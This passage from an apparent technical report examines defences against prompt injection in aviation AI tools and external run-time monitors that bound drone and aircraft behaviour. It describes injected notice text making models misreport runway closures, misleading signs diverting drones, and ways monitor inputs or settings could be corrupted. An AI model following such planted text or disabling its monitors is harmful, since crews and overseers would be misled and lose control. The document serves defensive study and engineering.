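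CaMeL's program-writing becomes worthwhile when requests vary and the tool can act, for example by filing a flight plan or messaging a crew.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues, keeps more of an ordinary agent's flexibility. Its planner chooses one step at a time and can change course after each result. Every piece of data has labels for trust and confidentiality, and anything derived from several pieces takes the most restrictive label of each kind. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner can query a quarantined model about the variable or open it, but opening it makes the planner's whole context untrusted, and policies then block consequential tools.

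Costa and colleagues also tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, a basic agent fell for 152 attacks and FIDES for 21. With the checks, neither fell for any, so the policies provided the security in both cases. The designs differed in how much work they could still do:

| Tasks completed, per cent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
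| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking failures were intended, because the task required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 per cent more tasks than the basic agent with checks, twice its advantage with GPT-4o.

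Microsoft has since added the design to its products as an experiment. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) reports that FIDES became part of the company's Agent Framework in May 2026, and its *Information-flow control* describes a trial in GitHub's command-line coding assistant. In the FIDES announcement, Microsoft advises developers to do without it if an agent has no privileged tools and the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That is sensible advice for most office software, but not for flight briefing, where a wrong answer is the main hazard.

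Google Chrome uses a looser design, partly inspired by CaMeL. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that approves or vetoes each action the agent proposes. This model receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content. The planning model reads web pages so that it can adapt to what it finds, and Parker accepts that this leaves it open to injection.

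### The cost in flexibility

Most of the failed tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' study failed because the agent had to commit to a program before it saw any data. Suppose the closure notice at XXAB referred readers to a separate document with shortened take-off distances for the other runway. An ordinary agent could fetch that document after reading the notice. The CaMeL program above would ignore it, because the planner had not included a step for fetching it, and would tell the dispatcher that 18/36 is usable without warning that it may be too short. FIDES could follow the reference if its policies allowed the lookup.

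In some runs, an agent that was asked for data on one machine or period received data for a similar one, and the program continued without detecting the error. The equivalent in a briefing would be an answer about tomorrow that contains yesterday's notices. An airline can guard against this by having the program compare the airport and dates in each result with those in the question, but someone must anticipate the error to add that check.

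The privileged model can also write a bad program without any attack. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It translates the program into a map of all the paths that execution could take and tests each path against written rules. A useful rule for the dispatcher's tool would be

A[ ¬report_usable U get_notices ]

which means that on every path, the tool reports no runway as usable until it has fetched the notices. If the check fails, CaMeLoT returns the offending path to the planner, which tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a program that would have been safe.

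### Who writes and maintains the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Willison quotes, that users have to specify and maintain the security policies. Microsoft says that for every tool on a new server, a developer has to define the structure of the results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to outputs, and write a policy or choose a ready-made one. In the Agent Framework, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted, which creates a security gap without any visible error. An airline would do better to treat unlabeled tools as untrusted.

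A policy can easily miss a case. The runway policy checks only for QMRLC, so it would miss QFALC, the code for a closed aerodrome, and report both runways as usable at an airport that had shut completely. A programmer might not know that QFALC exists, and a dispatcher who does might not be able to read the policy, so they would have to write it together and test it on old notices whose correct answers they already know.

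A policy that requires approval in every uncertain case leaves these questions to a dispatcher on shift, who has less time and perhaps less information to settle them. Willison also warns that people who see too many such requests start to approve them all. At XXAB, an approval button beside the denied call would let a busy dispatcher reopen 09/27 because of the planted sentence. The policy should therefore not let dispatchers override a coded closure, and they should have to obtain a valid cancellation from the airport instead.

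## Independent monitors that limit aircraft software

The runway policy at XXAB uses ordinary code to check a language model's result before anyone acts on it. Engineers have long protected flight-control software with a similar method called run-time assurance. A simple, verified monitor checks a complex component during operation and takes over when that component is about to break a safety limit. The method works very well for limits on position, height and speed, but less well for a written briefing, because code can check only part of what makes a briefing safe.

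### Simple software that guards complex software

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces run-time assurance to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and the computer scientist Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

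In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can prove nothing about a faster one. They run the fast program but give it access to the list only through a small verified object, which lets it reorder items but not add, delete or change them. Verified code then checks the order in one pass. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could do the fast program's job.

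Flight control is harder, because nobody can tell from a single command to a control surface whether it is right. Sha's solution is to judge the state the command would lead to. The system carries out the command if the simple controller could still recover the aircraft from that state, and rejects it otherwise. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the older laws can handle.

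A simple and reliable core for the critical functions matters more than the number of software versions. An alternative is to write several versions of the complex software and let them check each other. Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, found that dividing the effort among versions can lower reliability as well as raise it, according to a summary by Foo.

### The aviation standard

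ASTM International, a standards body, published an aviation standard for the method in 2017 and revised it four years later. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has the number F3269-21. Its committee had drones in mind, but allows that it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. The standard applies the term "complex function" to anything that has not gone through aviation's accepted design checks, with machine learning among the examples. A language model would clearly qualify. Four verified parts surround the complex function:

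- An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies before the other parts use them.
- A safety monitor continuously compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or the output of the complex function, with set limits.
- One or more recovery functions provide a safe alternative, such as a climb or a landing.
- A switch passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function.

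The most important security requirement is that the switch accept its selection only from the safety monitor. The complex function has no connection through which it could choose the source. Even if planted text changes everything a language model writes, the model's output can't keep the model in control.

The monitor uses two limits. The system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one, so the inner one triggers the recovery. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the monitor to detect the problem, the switch to act and the recovery function to take effect before the aircraft reaches the outer limit.

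The designer also has to work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. If a drone's monitor works day and night but its automatic landing works only in daylight, coverage is limited to daylight, and the standard forbids relying on the system after dark.

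Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, explain that the surrounding parts need the same level of assurance the complex function would have needed. The expensive verification therefore moves to smaller programs. A developer can then change the complex function after certification with little new approval work, which would be an advantage with language models that providers replace every few months. ASTM warns designers not to use the method to excuse a poor complex function.

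*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

### A drone approaching a geofence

Suppose a language model chooses where a small drone flies, and the operator has set a geofence, a boundary the drone must not cross. The drone is flying straight at the boundary at 20 m/s. The monitor and brakes need 0.5 seconds to respond, after which the drone slows at 4 m/s². The distance it needs is

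stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 m

The monitor must therefore take over at least 60 metres from the boundary. This calculation does not use the model's prompt or output, so the drone would brake at the same place even if someone got the model to treat the fence as moved or the flight as exempt.

The figure of 60 metres assumes the drone keeps a steady speed during the half-second delay. If the model ordered an acceleration of 3 m/s² just before the takeover, the drone would cover 10.4 metres in that time and reach 21.5 m/s, and it would need about 68 metres in all. So the designer has to assume the worst command the model could give and add a margin for wind and position errors.

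A slower drone can go closer. At 5 m/s it needs less than 6 metres, so the monitor recalculates the threshold all the time:

```
stop = speed * 0.5 + speed**2 / (2 * 4)

if distance_to_fence <= stop + margin:
    select(BRAKE)
else:
    select(MODEL)
```

Here `speed` is the speed towards the fence. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between obeying a limit now and being able to keep obeying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver can stop it in time. Similarly, the drone at 20 m/s is still inside its fence at 40 metres but can no longer stop before crossing it. A monitor that waited for the drone to cross the fence would act too late to keep it inside.

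### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16s in 2014, has the best flight record of these monitors. The complex component being monitored is the pilot. ASTM lists ground collision avoidance as an example and classes the pilot as an unassured function because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or pass out.

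Auto GCAS predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science reports two similar cases over Nevada, in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet and the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up.

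Totals for the aircraft and pilots saved by automatic ground collision avoidance vary a little, probably because they date from different times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, one of its developers, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The totals count only saves, so they do not give a failure rate. Crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground cause three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory believes the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

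Neither Auto GCAS nor the component it guards uses machine learning. Auto GCAS's record supports the architecture, because a monitor that ignores the reason for a dive responds the same way to an unconscious pilot and a misled model. The record does not show how often a learned controller would need the monitor to intervene.

### Limits and safety pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test autonomous control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a monitor called Guardrails on this aircraft in September 2024. An AI pilot can fly the X-62A, but in these tests a human flew it and tried to break the monitor's limits.

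A jet can't stop in the air, so the fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees. The radius of such a turn is

R = V² / (g · tan φ)

where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, R is about 2.4 km. A jet flying straight at a fence would get that much closer before it was flying parallel to it, and would need more room still to roll into the turn.

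Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin, h, to any limit along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback,  with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply the system intervenes. If β were 1, the fallback would have a weight of 5 per cent at a margin of 3 and 61 per cent at a margin of 0.5. The weight reaches 100 per cent at zero margin, so the pilot loses authority gradually and has none left at the edge of the safe region.

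The aircraft stayed within its geofence and altitude limits at all 14 test points. In one run, the pilot tried to climb above the 22,700-foot ceiling and then descend below the 18,700-foot floor. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits over ten minutes. The load on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the software restricted only the commanded load, and the real aircraft followed commands less precisely than the simplified model. Near the altitude floor, the system intervened earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed gently while the pilot kept pushing against the limit.

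A hostile human pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a misled model, since the monitor handles commands the same way regardless of their source. However, a learned controller might change its commands faster than a human can, and these flights did not test that. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so an independent replication would be useful.

Flight-test teams usually also add a safety pilot. In the standard's terms, the safety pilot is a recovery function for situations the programmers did not anticipate. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft with a neural-network controller that flew under this arrangement for two decades. They also describe a design for a learning autopilot with two layers of protection. The first is automatic recovery, and the second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. On the X-62A,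 the pilot ended one test run by taking over from Guardrails.

A person can recognise dangers that no rule covers but needs longer to act. If the operator took 2 seconds to respond instead of 0.5, the drone's stopping distance would grow from 60 to 90 metres.

### Misleading signs and the models that read them

Some experimental drones and vehicles use a model that reads both images and text, so anyone who can put up a sign in the camera's view can add text to the model's input. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *CHAI* on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

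| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof for an emergency landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Find a particular police car from a drone | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Choose a car's next action in a street scene | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Stop a small robot car before an obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |

The first three tasks used images that had not been used to design the signs. The last used a real robot and printed paper. In simulated flights, the drone always landed on the clear roof without a sign, but it went to a debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when a sign was present.

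GPT-4o identified that the robot car might hit something but still told it to go ahead, citing the sign. GPT-6.2 Astra made a similar mistake with the St. Louis notice. Some signs contained orders to the model, while the landing sign contained a false claim about the roof.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist much better, so these rates are a poor estimate for a drone built today. They are still a good reason to put a limit outside the model, because whoever designs that limit doesn't have to guess how a future model will respond to a new sign.

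The limit would have helped more in some of these tasks than in others. A distance sensor wired to the brakes would have stopped the robot car. A geofence would not have saved the drone from the debris, because both roofs could lie inside the permitted area. The designer would need a separate sensor to check whether the landing surface was flat and clear. A drone that follows the wrong car does not break any limit on position or speed.

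Zhang, Braunl and colleagues (2024), in *SafeEmbodAI*, tested a simple outside check on a simulated robot that GPT-4o steered towards a red can. The attacker added misleading text to the human operator's instructions. The defence combined a warning in the system prompt, a record of the robot's previous step, and a rule that used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Before the robot moved a distance d, code checked that

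lidar distance − |d| ≥ safety distance

in every direction within a set angle of its heading. The researchers scored each run as 1 if the robot reached the can and lower if it ran out of time or crashed, with crashes penalised more heavily.

| Obstacles | No attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Attack, undefended | Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
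| Fixed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Moving | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Fixed and moving | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The defence raised every score, but Zhang and colleagues tested its three parts only together, so the lidar rule's contribution is unknown. Even with the warning in the prompt, the model detected the attack in only 32 to 53 per cent of steps. The gain under attack was smallest with moving obstacles, perhaps partly because the lidar rule checks the path before a movement and something can enter the path afterwards. The rule also could not stop text that merely sent the robot away from the can.

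### What the guarantee depends on

A monitor's guarantee holds only if the attacker can't manipulate the monitor's inputs. A sign can mislead a model that reads camera images but has no effect on a satellite receiver or an altimeter. If the monitor used a second language model to check the same picture, the sign might mislead both models. Other sensors can also be attacked. False satellite signals could shift the drone's apparent position and defeat the geofence, and Zhang and colleagues mention reflective surfaces that disturb lidar. The input manager's consistency checks, such as comparing satellite position with measured acceleration, make such attacks harder but don't rule them out.

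The monitor's settings are also inputs that can be corrupted. If an operator lets a language model read NOTAMs and update the drone's geofence from the free text, planted text could move the fence, and the monitor would enforce the wrong one. The fence should come from coded fields or a person, and the model should have no permission to change it. Sha similarly requires of the whole architecture that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. The simple part must also get processing time when it needs it. If the model's software used up the processor for two seconds, the 60-metre calculation would no longer hold.

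The designer must also be able to define the safe region in terms the monitor can measure. Distance from a fence is easy to measure, but an aircraft has many moving parts and flies in changing weather, so engineers use simplified models. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Guardrails, for example, treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind.

Finally, the fallback has to be safe. Braking to a hover works for a small drone until its battery runs low. An immediate landing may be safe over a field but dangerous over a crowd. A German Aerospace Center project used flight termination as the fallback for a cargo drone, which made sense because the drone flew over unpopulated areas and the geofence kept it there. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground, so the designers made Auto GCAS disable itself when a system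 it relies on has failed.

### False takeovers

A monitor with wide margins prevents more accidents but interrupts more safe flights. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the term "nuisance" for interventions that are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive, and warns that these interventions erode pilots' trust.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The team therefore measured when pilots themselves would act, in a 1995 study where pilots dived at the ground from various angles and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers chose a margin of 1.5 seconds. The system acts only when less than that remains before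 a recovery would scrape the ground, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or switch the system off.

An off switch helps pilots trust the system, but a language model should never have access to the switch. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that controls a robot's safety features could disable them if an attacker asked it to.

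Attackers may also trigger takeovers on purpose. Planted text that keeps sending a drone towards its fence can't get it across, but could stop it from delivering anything. ASTM advises designers to prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback. Some monitors return control as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a set condition, such as a person's approval. Waiting seems better when a language model controls the drone, because the planted text may still be in the model's context and could send the drone straight back towards the fence.

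### Why a briefing is harder to bound

The severity floor is a small monitor of this kind for a briefing tool. It protects only the rating, and the rest of the output is not well suited to this type of monitoring.

A drone's monitor can measure where the model's commands take the aircraft without interpreting the commands themselves. It can allow a wrong turn as long as the drone still has room to stop. With a briefing, the text itself is the hazard, and it has no effect to measure until a crew acts on it. A monitor would therefore have to judge whether each sentence is true, which is roughly the task the operator gave the language model.

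A briefing can also go from correct to dangerous when one word changes from "closed" to "open", with no stage in between at which a monitor could step in. A drone, by contrast, approaches its fence gradually, so the designer can place a trigger well before the boundary.

The natural fallback, showing the crew the original notice, is also a problem because that notice contains the planted text. ASTM's rules allow a recovery function to use only data that have passed the input manager's checks, and no format check can establish that a sentence in Item E is true. The recovery function can still use the coded fields, which are reliable in this scenario but often too vague for planning a flight.

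Unlike a drone, a briefing doesn't require a decision within half a second, so a tool can hold back a doubtful summary while a dispatcher calls the airport.

Sha's sorting example suggests a more limited use of the model that code could check completely. The model would rank the notices by importance, and ordinary code would print each one unchanged. Code can easily confirm that every notice appears exactly once, and can move any notice with a runway-closure code to the top. The model could then no longer hide a closure or report it as open in its own words. Planted text could still push a vaguely coded notice down the list, and the crew would still read whatever the attacker had written in Item E. They would also lose the short summary that made the tool attractive.

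## What regulators ask before a safety function is trusted

An outside monitor adds little safety if nobody has shown that it works. Aviation engineers have an established way to decide how much evidence is enough. They work out what would happen if a function failed, and the more serious the consequences, the more rigorous its development must be. A rule in a system prompt can't meet most of the stricter requirements, and testing alone can't make up for that. But these requirements don't apply to many tools that read notices, because those tools are used on the ground and only give advice.

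### Severity sets the rigour

A safety assessment assigns each part of an aircraft's software a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how strictly developers must specify, check and control it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, matches five levels to five classes of failure. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, labels the levels A to E. For large aeroplanes, certification guidance also gives a maximum acceptable rate for each class of failure.

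| Level | Class of failure | Typical effect | Acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| B | Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a badly overloaded crew | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| C | Major | Much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | Slightly smaller margins | 1 in 1,000 |
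| E | No safety effect | None | No limit |

These rates apply to the failure of an aircraft function, whatever the cause. Engineers don't give software a failure rate as they would a pump, because software doesn't wear out. A software error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so engineers rely on rigorous development to keep errors out.

The level depends on both what the software does and how people use it. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system whose failure could cause the loss of control of a small drone. On an airliner, that kind of failure would call for level A.

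### A prompt rule against the usual demands

The rule that a tool must never describe a closed runway as usable is a clear requirement, and an engineer could trace it up to an obvious hazard. Tracing it down to the implementation is possible in the severity floor, where someone can point to the line of code that turns QMRLC into RED, but nobody can point to the weights in a language model that carry out the rule. The FAA describes these traceability links as broken for any learned system, because the lowest-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself. Its example is a network with thousands of weights, and a commercial language model has billions.

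Verification is also difficult for learned systems. At level A, developers must test every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. The software that runs a language model performs much the same multiplications for every prompt, so a question about the weather would exercise most of the code without showing how the model handles closed runways. Engineers also normally list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned system's anomalous behaviour.

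The severity floor is much easier to verify. With four letters after the initial Q, the number of possible codes is

26⁴ = 456,976

A computer can check every case of the lookup against the table of minimum ratings in seconds. This would prove that the code matches the table, but not that the table is right.

At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must do part of the verification. An airline could have a separate team do this for a prompt rule, but it can't make the rule independent of the hazard. The rule and the planted text act on the same calculation, so text that misleads the model also disables the rule.

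To control changes, an airline can keep the prompt under version control and review every edit. But the prompt's effect also depends on the supplier's model. If the supplier retrains or replaces that model, a safety rule can become weaker even though its wording hasn't changed. In the test of 32 models, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 was 3 points worse than its two predecessors at resisting instructions in tool output.

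The FAA expects every new version of a learned system to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often a developer can update it. An airline could ask its supplier for a fixed version and long notice before retiring it. The airline would still have to repeat its tests at each replacement, and evidence from the old version would be only a rough guide to the new one.

The FAA also wants engineers to treat AI as an algorithm and to avoid describing it as a human, because doing so blurs who is responsible. A system prompt reads like instructions to a colleague, so its author may feel that writing down a duty hands it to the AI. The FAA considers the duty to remain with the system's designer and the AI's developer. For a briefing tool, these may be separate companies, and the one that wrote the prompt may know little about how the other trained the model.

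### How many clean tests are enough

Where tracing fails, the FAA suggests extensive stress testing as one possible substitute. The value of a clean test record is easy to calculate. As in the arithmetic of repeated attacks, a system that fails with probability p on each of n independent trials passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

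(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

No commercial model understated any of the 40 held-out notices under Brooker's written rule. By this formula, that record is compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in 14. Even this bound is optimistic, because the 40 attacks used only 12 wordings. If attacks with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 12 trials, and the bound rises to 22 per cent.

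Software could run 300,000 trials in less than a day if each took five seconds and 20 ran at once. It is harder to find 300,000 cases that differ in ways that matter. Brooker's whole archive contained 1,398 notices, and testers who ran each one 200 times would learn a lot about how the system handles those notices but rather little about how it would handle the next one. One failure in 100,000 is also a less strict target than it looks. At EUROCONTROL's operations centre, which handles about 700 notices a day, it would mean an error roughly every five months.

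For the most severe failures, testing can't feasibly show that a system is reliable enough. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, who worked at NASA, made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for about 3 billion hours without failing. That would take about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

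Having several versions of a program check each other doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming the versions fail independently at such low rates would require the same testing the method was supposed to avoid. The objection applies at least as strongly to a panel of language models, which probably share many errors because their developers train them on similar text.

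An adversary makes the statistics worse, because a random test estimates

failure rate = sum over all texts x of (chance of meeting x) × (chance of failing on x)

A dangerous wording may be so rare in ordinary traffic that it adds almost nothing to the overall failure rate, but an attacker who knows the wording can use it every time. A model that fails on one text in a million would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 300,000 random trials without a failure, and would then fail on the attacker's first attempt.

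More random trials would show that such texts are rarer, but not how hard they are for an attacker to find. Checking all 456,976 codes leaves no untested input for an attacker to discover.

### Errors with no attacker

A tool also has to be accurate when nobody is attacking it. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 radio calls from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. For each call, the models read a correct transcript and had to identify the speaker, the action and details such as the callsign and taxiway.

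Ordinary accuracy scores count a missed greeting and a missed callsign as equal errors. Chang and colleagues instead asked five licensed tower controllers in Beijing to rate how much each kind of detail matters to safety. The callsign received a weight of 1.00, the runway 0.95, another vehicle 0.65, a radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05. The score for each call is

score = r × (weight of critical details identified ÷ weight of all critical details)

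If the model identifies the action correctly, r is 1. If not, r is 0 for a high-risk action such as holding or taxiing, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one. When a controller tells an aircraft to give way to a vehicle, the critical details are the callsign, weighted 1.00, and the vehicle, weighted 0.65. A model that gets only the vehicle wrong scores 1.00/1.65, or 0.61, and one that gets only the callsign wrong scores 0.65/1.65, or 0.39. A model that mistakes the instruction for permission to taxi scores 0.

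The two Gemini 3 models averaged 0.69 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.68. The other eight scored between 0.26 and 0.52. GPT-5.1 got the action and every critical detail right in only 42 per cent of calls, the best result on that stricter measure.

In Chang and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 without the penalty for a wrong action, so it lost more points by mistaking one kind of action for another than by missing details such as runway identifiers. This suggests a different weakness from the errors in detail that they emphasise.

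The results probably understate what a finished product could do, because the models had no examples to copy and no earlier calls for context. GPT-4o mini scored 0.41 at telling pilots from controllers, which is worse than guessing, so the answer format or the missing context may have caused some of the errors. But when general-purpose speech recognisers supplied the transcripts, GPT-4o mini's safety score fell from 0.45 to 0.07 at best, and it got no call completely right.

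Gaps in factual knowledge are another source of error. Brooker and Hughes (2026), in *Pre-Flight*, gave 44 models 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations, international and American regulations, and general aviation. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 82.7 per cent, with 52 wrong answers. The top score had been about 75 per cent in early 2025. Aviation professionals who tried some of the questions at a conference scored around 95 per cent, but they were a small group of volunteers and nobody controlled the conditions.

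American regulations were the hardest large category. On average, 31 models failed 53 per cent of these questions, compared with about 23 per cent on ground operations and on international rules. Flaws in the test caused some of these failures. When nearly all the models agreed on an answer that the key marked as wrong, the researchers checked the regulations and found two errors in the key. They suspect a few more, and four questions refer to figures that the models were not given.

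Neither study gives a failure rate for a briefing tool. A multiple-choice test shows whether a model recognises the right answer from memory, whereas a real tool could look up the regulation. Brooker and Hughes limit their test to business operations that are not safety-critical, and warn against treating a high score as proof that a model is fit for use. On Brooker's clean notices, where the task was narrow and the prompt defined each rating, the five commercial models understated one verdict in 200. The contrast between the two studies supports giving a model a small, well-defined job, and European regulators are moving towards this approach.

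### Aircraft, ground systems and advice

Assurance levels began with onboard equipment. An airline can't install new avionics software in a certified aircraft without getting the change approved, and the evidence has to match the software's assurance level. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains that ground systems for air traffic management have their own scale, the software assurance level (SWAL). Apps on a pilot's tablet face lighter rules, but regulators generally allow them only for functions whose failure would have little or no effect.

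In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed when airlines and other approved organisations should qualify the AI tools they use, which means formally showing that people can depend on them. A tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on an output without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

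EASA's condition for leaving the tool unqualified is that users actually verify its output. Dispatchers meet it if they read every original notice after the summary, but then the tool saves them no work. If they read only the summary, they are relying on the tool. Some apps keep the originals one click away, but that doesn't meet the condition unless dispatchers read them. An airline would therefore need to observe how its staff work before it could claim the exemption.

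### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The consultation ran for three months and covered subjects including AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal sets general requirements for trustworthy AI but does not yet link them to the rules for each part of aviation.

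The agency classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A level 0 system processes information in the background, and a level 1 system assists a person who makes the decision. A level 2 system can act under human oversight, and a level 3 system works with limited human intervention or none. A NOTAM briefing tool is level 1, and a drone steered by a language model would be level 2 or 3.

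A system with a low level of automation can still be risky, since bad advice can lead a crew to land on a closed runway. EASA therefore considers the effect on safety as well as the level of automation, according to its comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The agency told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical a function AI may perform. It would also bar safety-related systems from learning while in service and require developers to introduce new versions through a controlled and documented process. That last condition would be hard to meet if a supplier can change its model without notice.

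Organisations would also have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. For a briefing tool, a good indicator would be how often the model rates a notice below the severity floor. Code would correct these ratings anyway, but a sudden rise in their frequency would show that a new model version had got worse or that someone was tampering with notices.

Whether these rules apply to language models is still unsettled. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, places language models under "hybrid AI", alongside systems that combine learning with logical reasoning.

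EASA published proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from stored rules and facts) and level 3 automation. mefby reports that it also includes generative language models, and that developers could use ready-made ones under strict limits on criticality and after careful performance evaluation. The paper isn't binding, and EASA says it is not yet definitive guidance.

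Every application would go through safety, security and ethics assessments, whatever its level. The depth of most other work would vary with the risk. mefby also describes a possible credit for AI that makes operations safer overall, which could lower the required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

Nobody can trace a learned system's output to a written rule, so EASA proposes a declared operational domain instead. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes the AI component's domain as the conditions under which the component must work as expected. Developers also use this domain to choose training data. For a camera that looks for runways, the domain could set limits on light, weather and distance.

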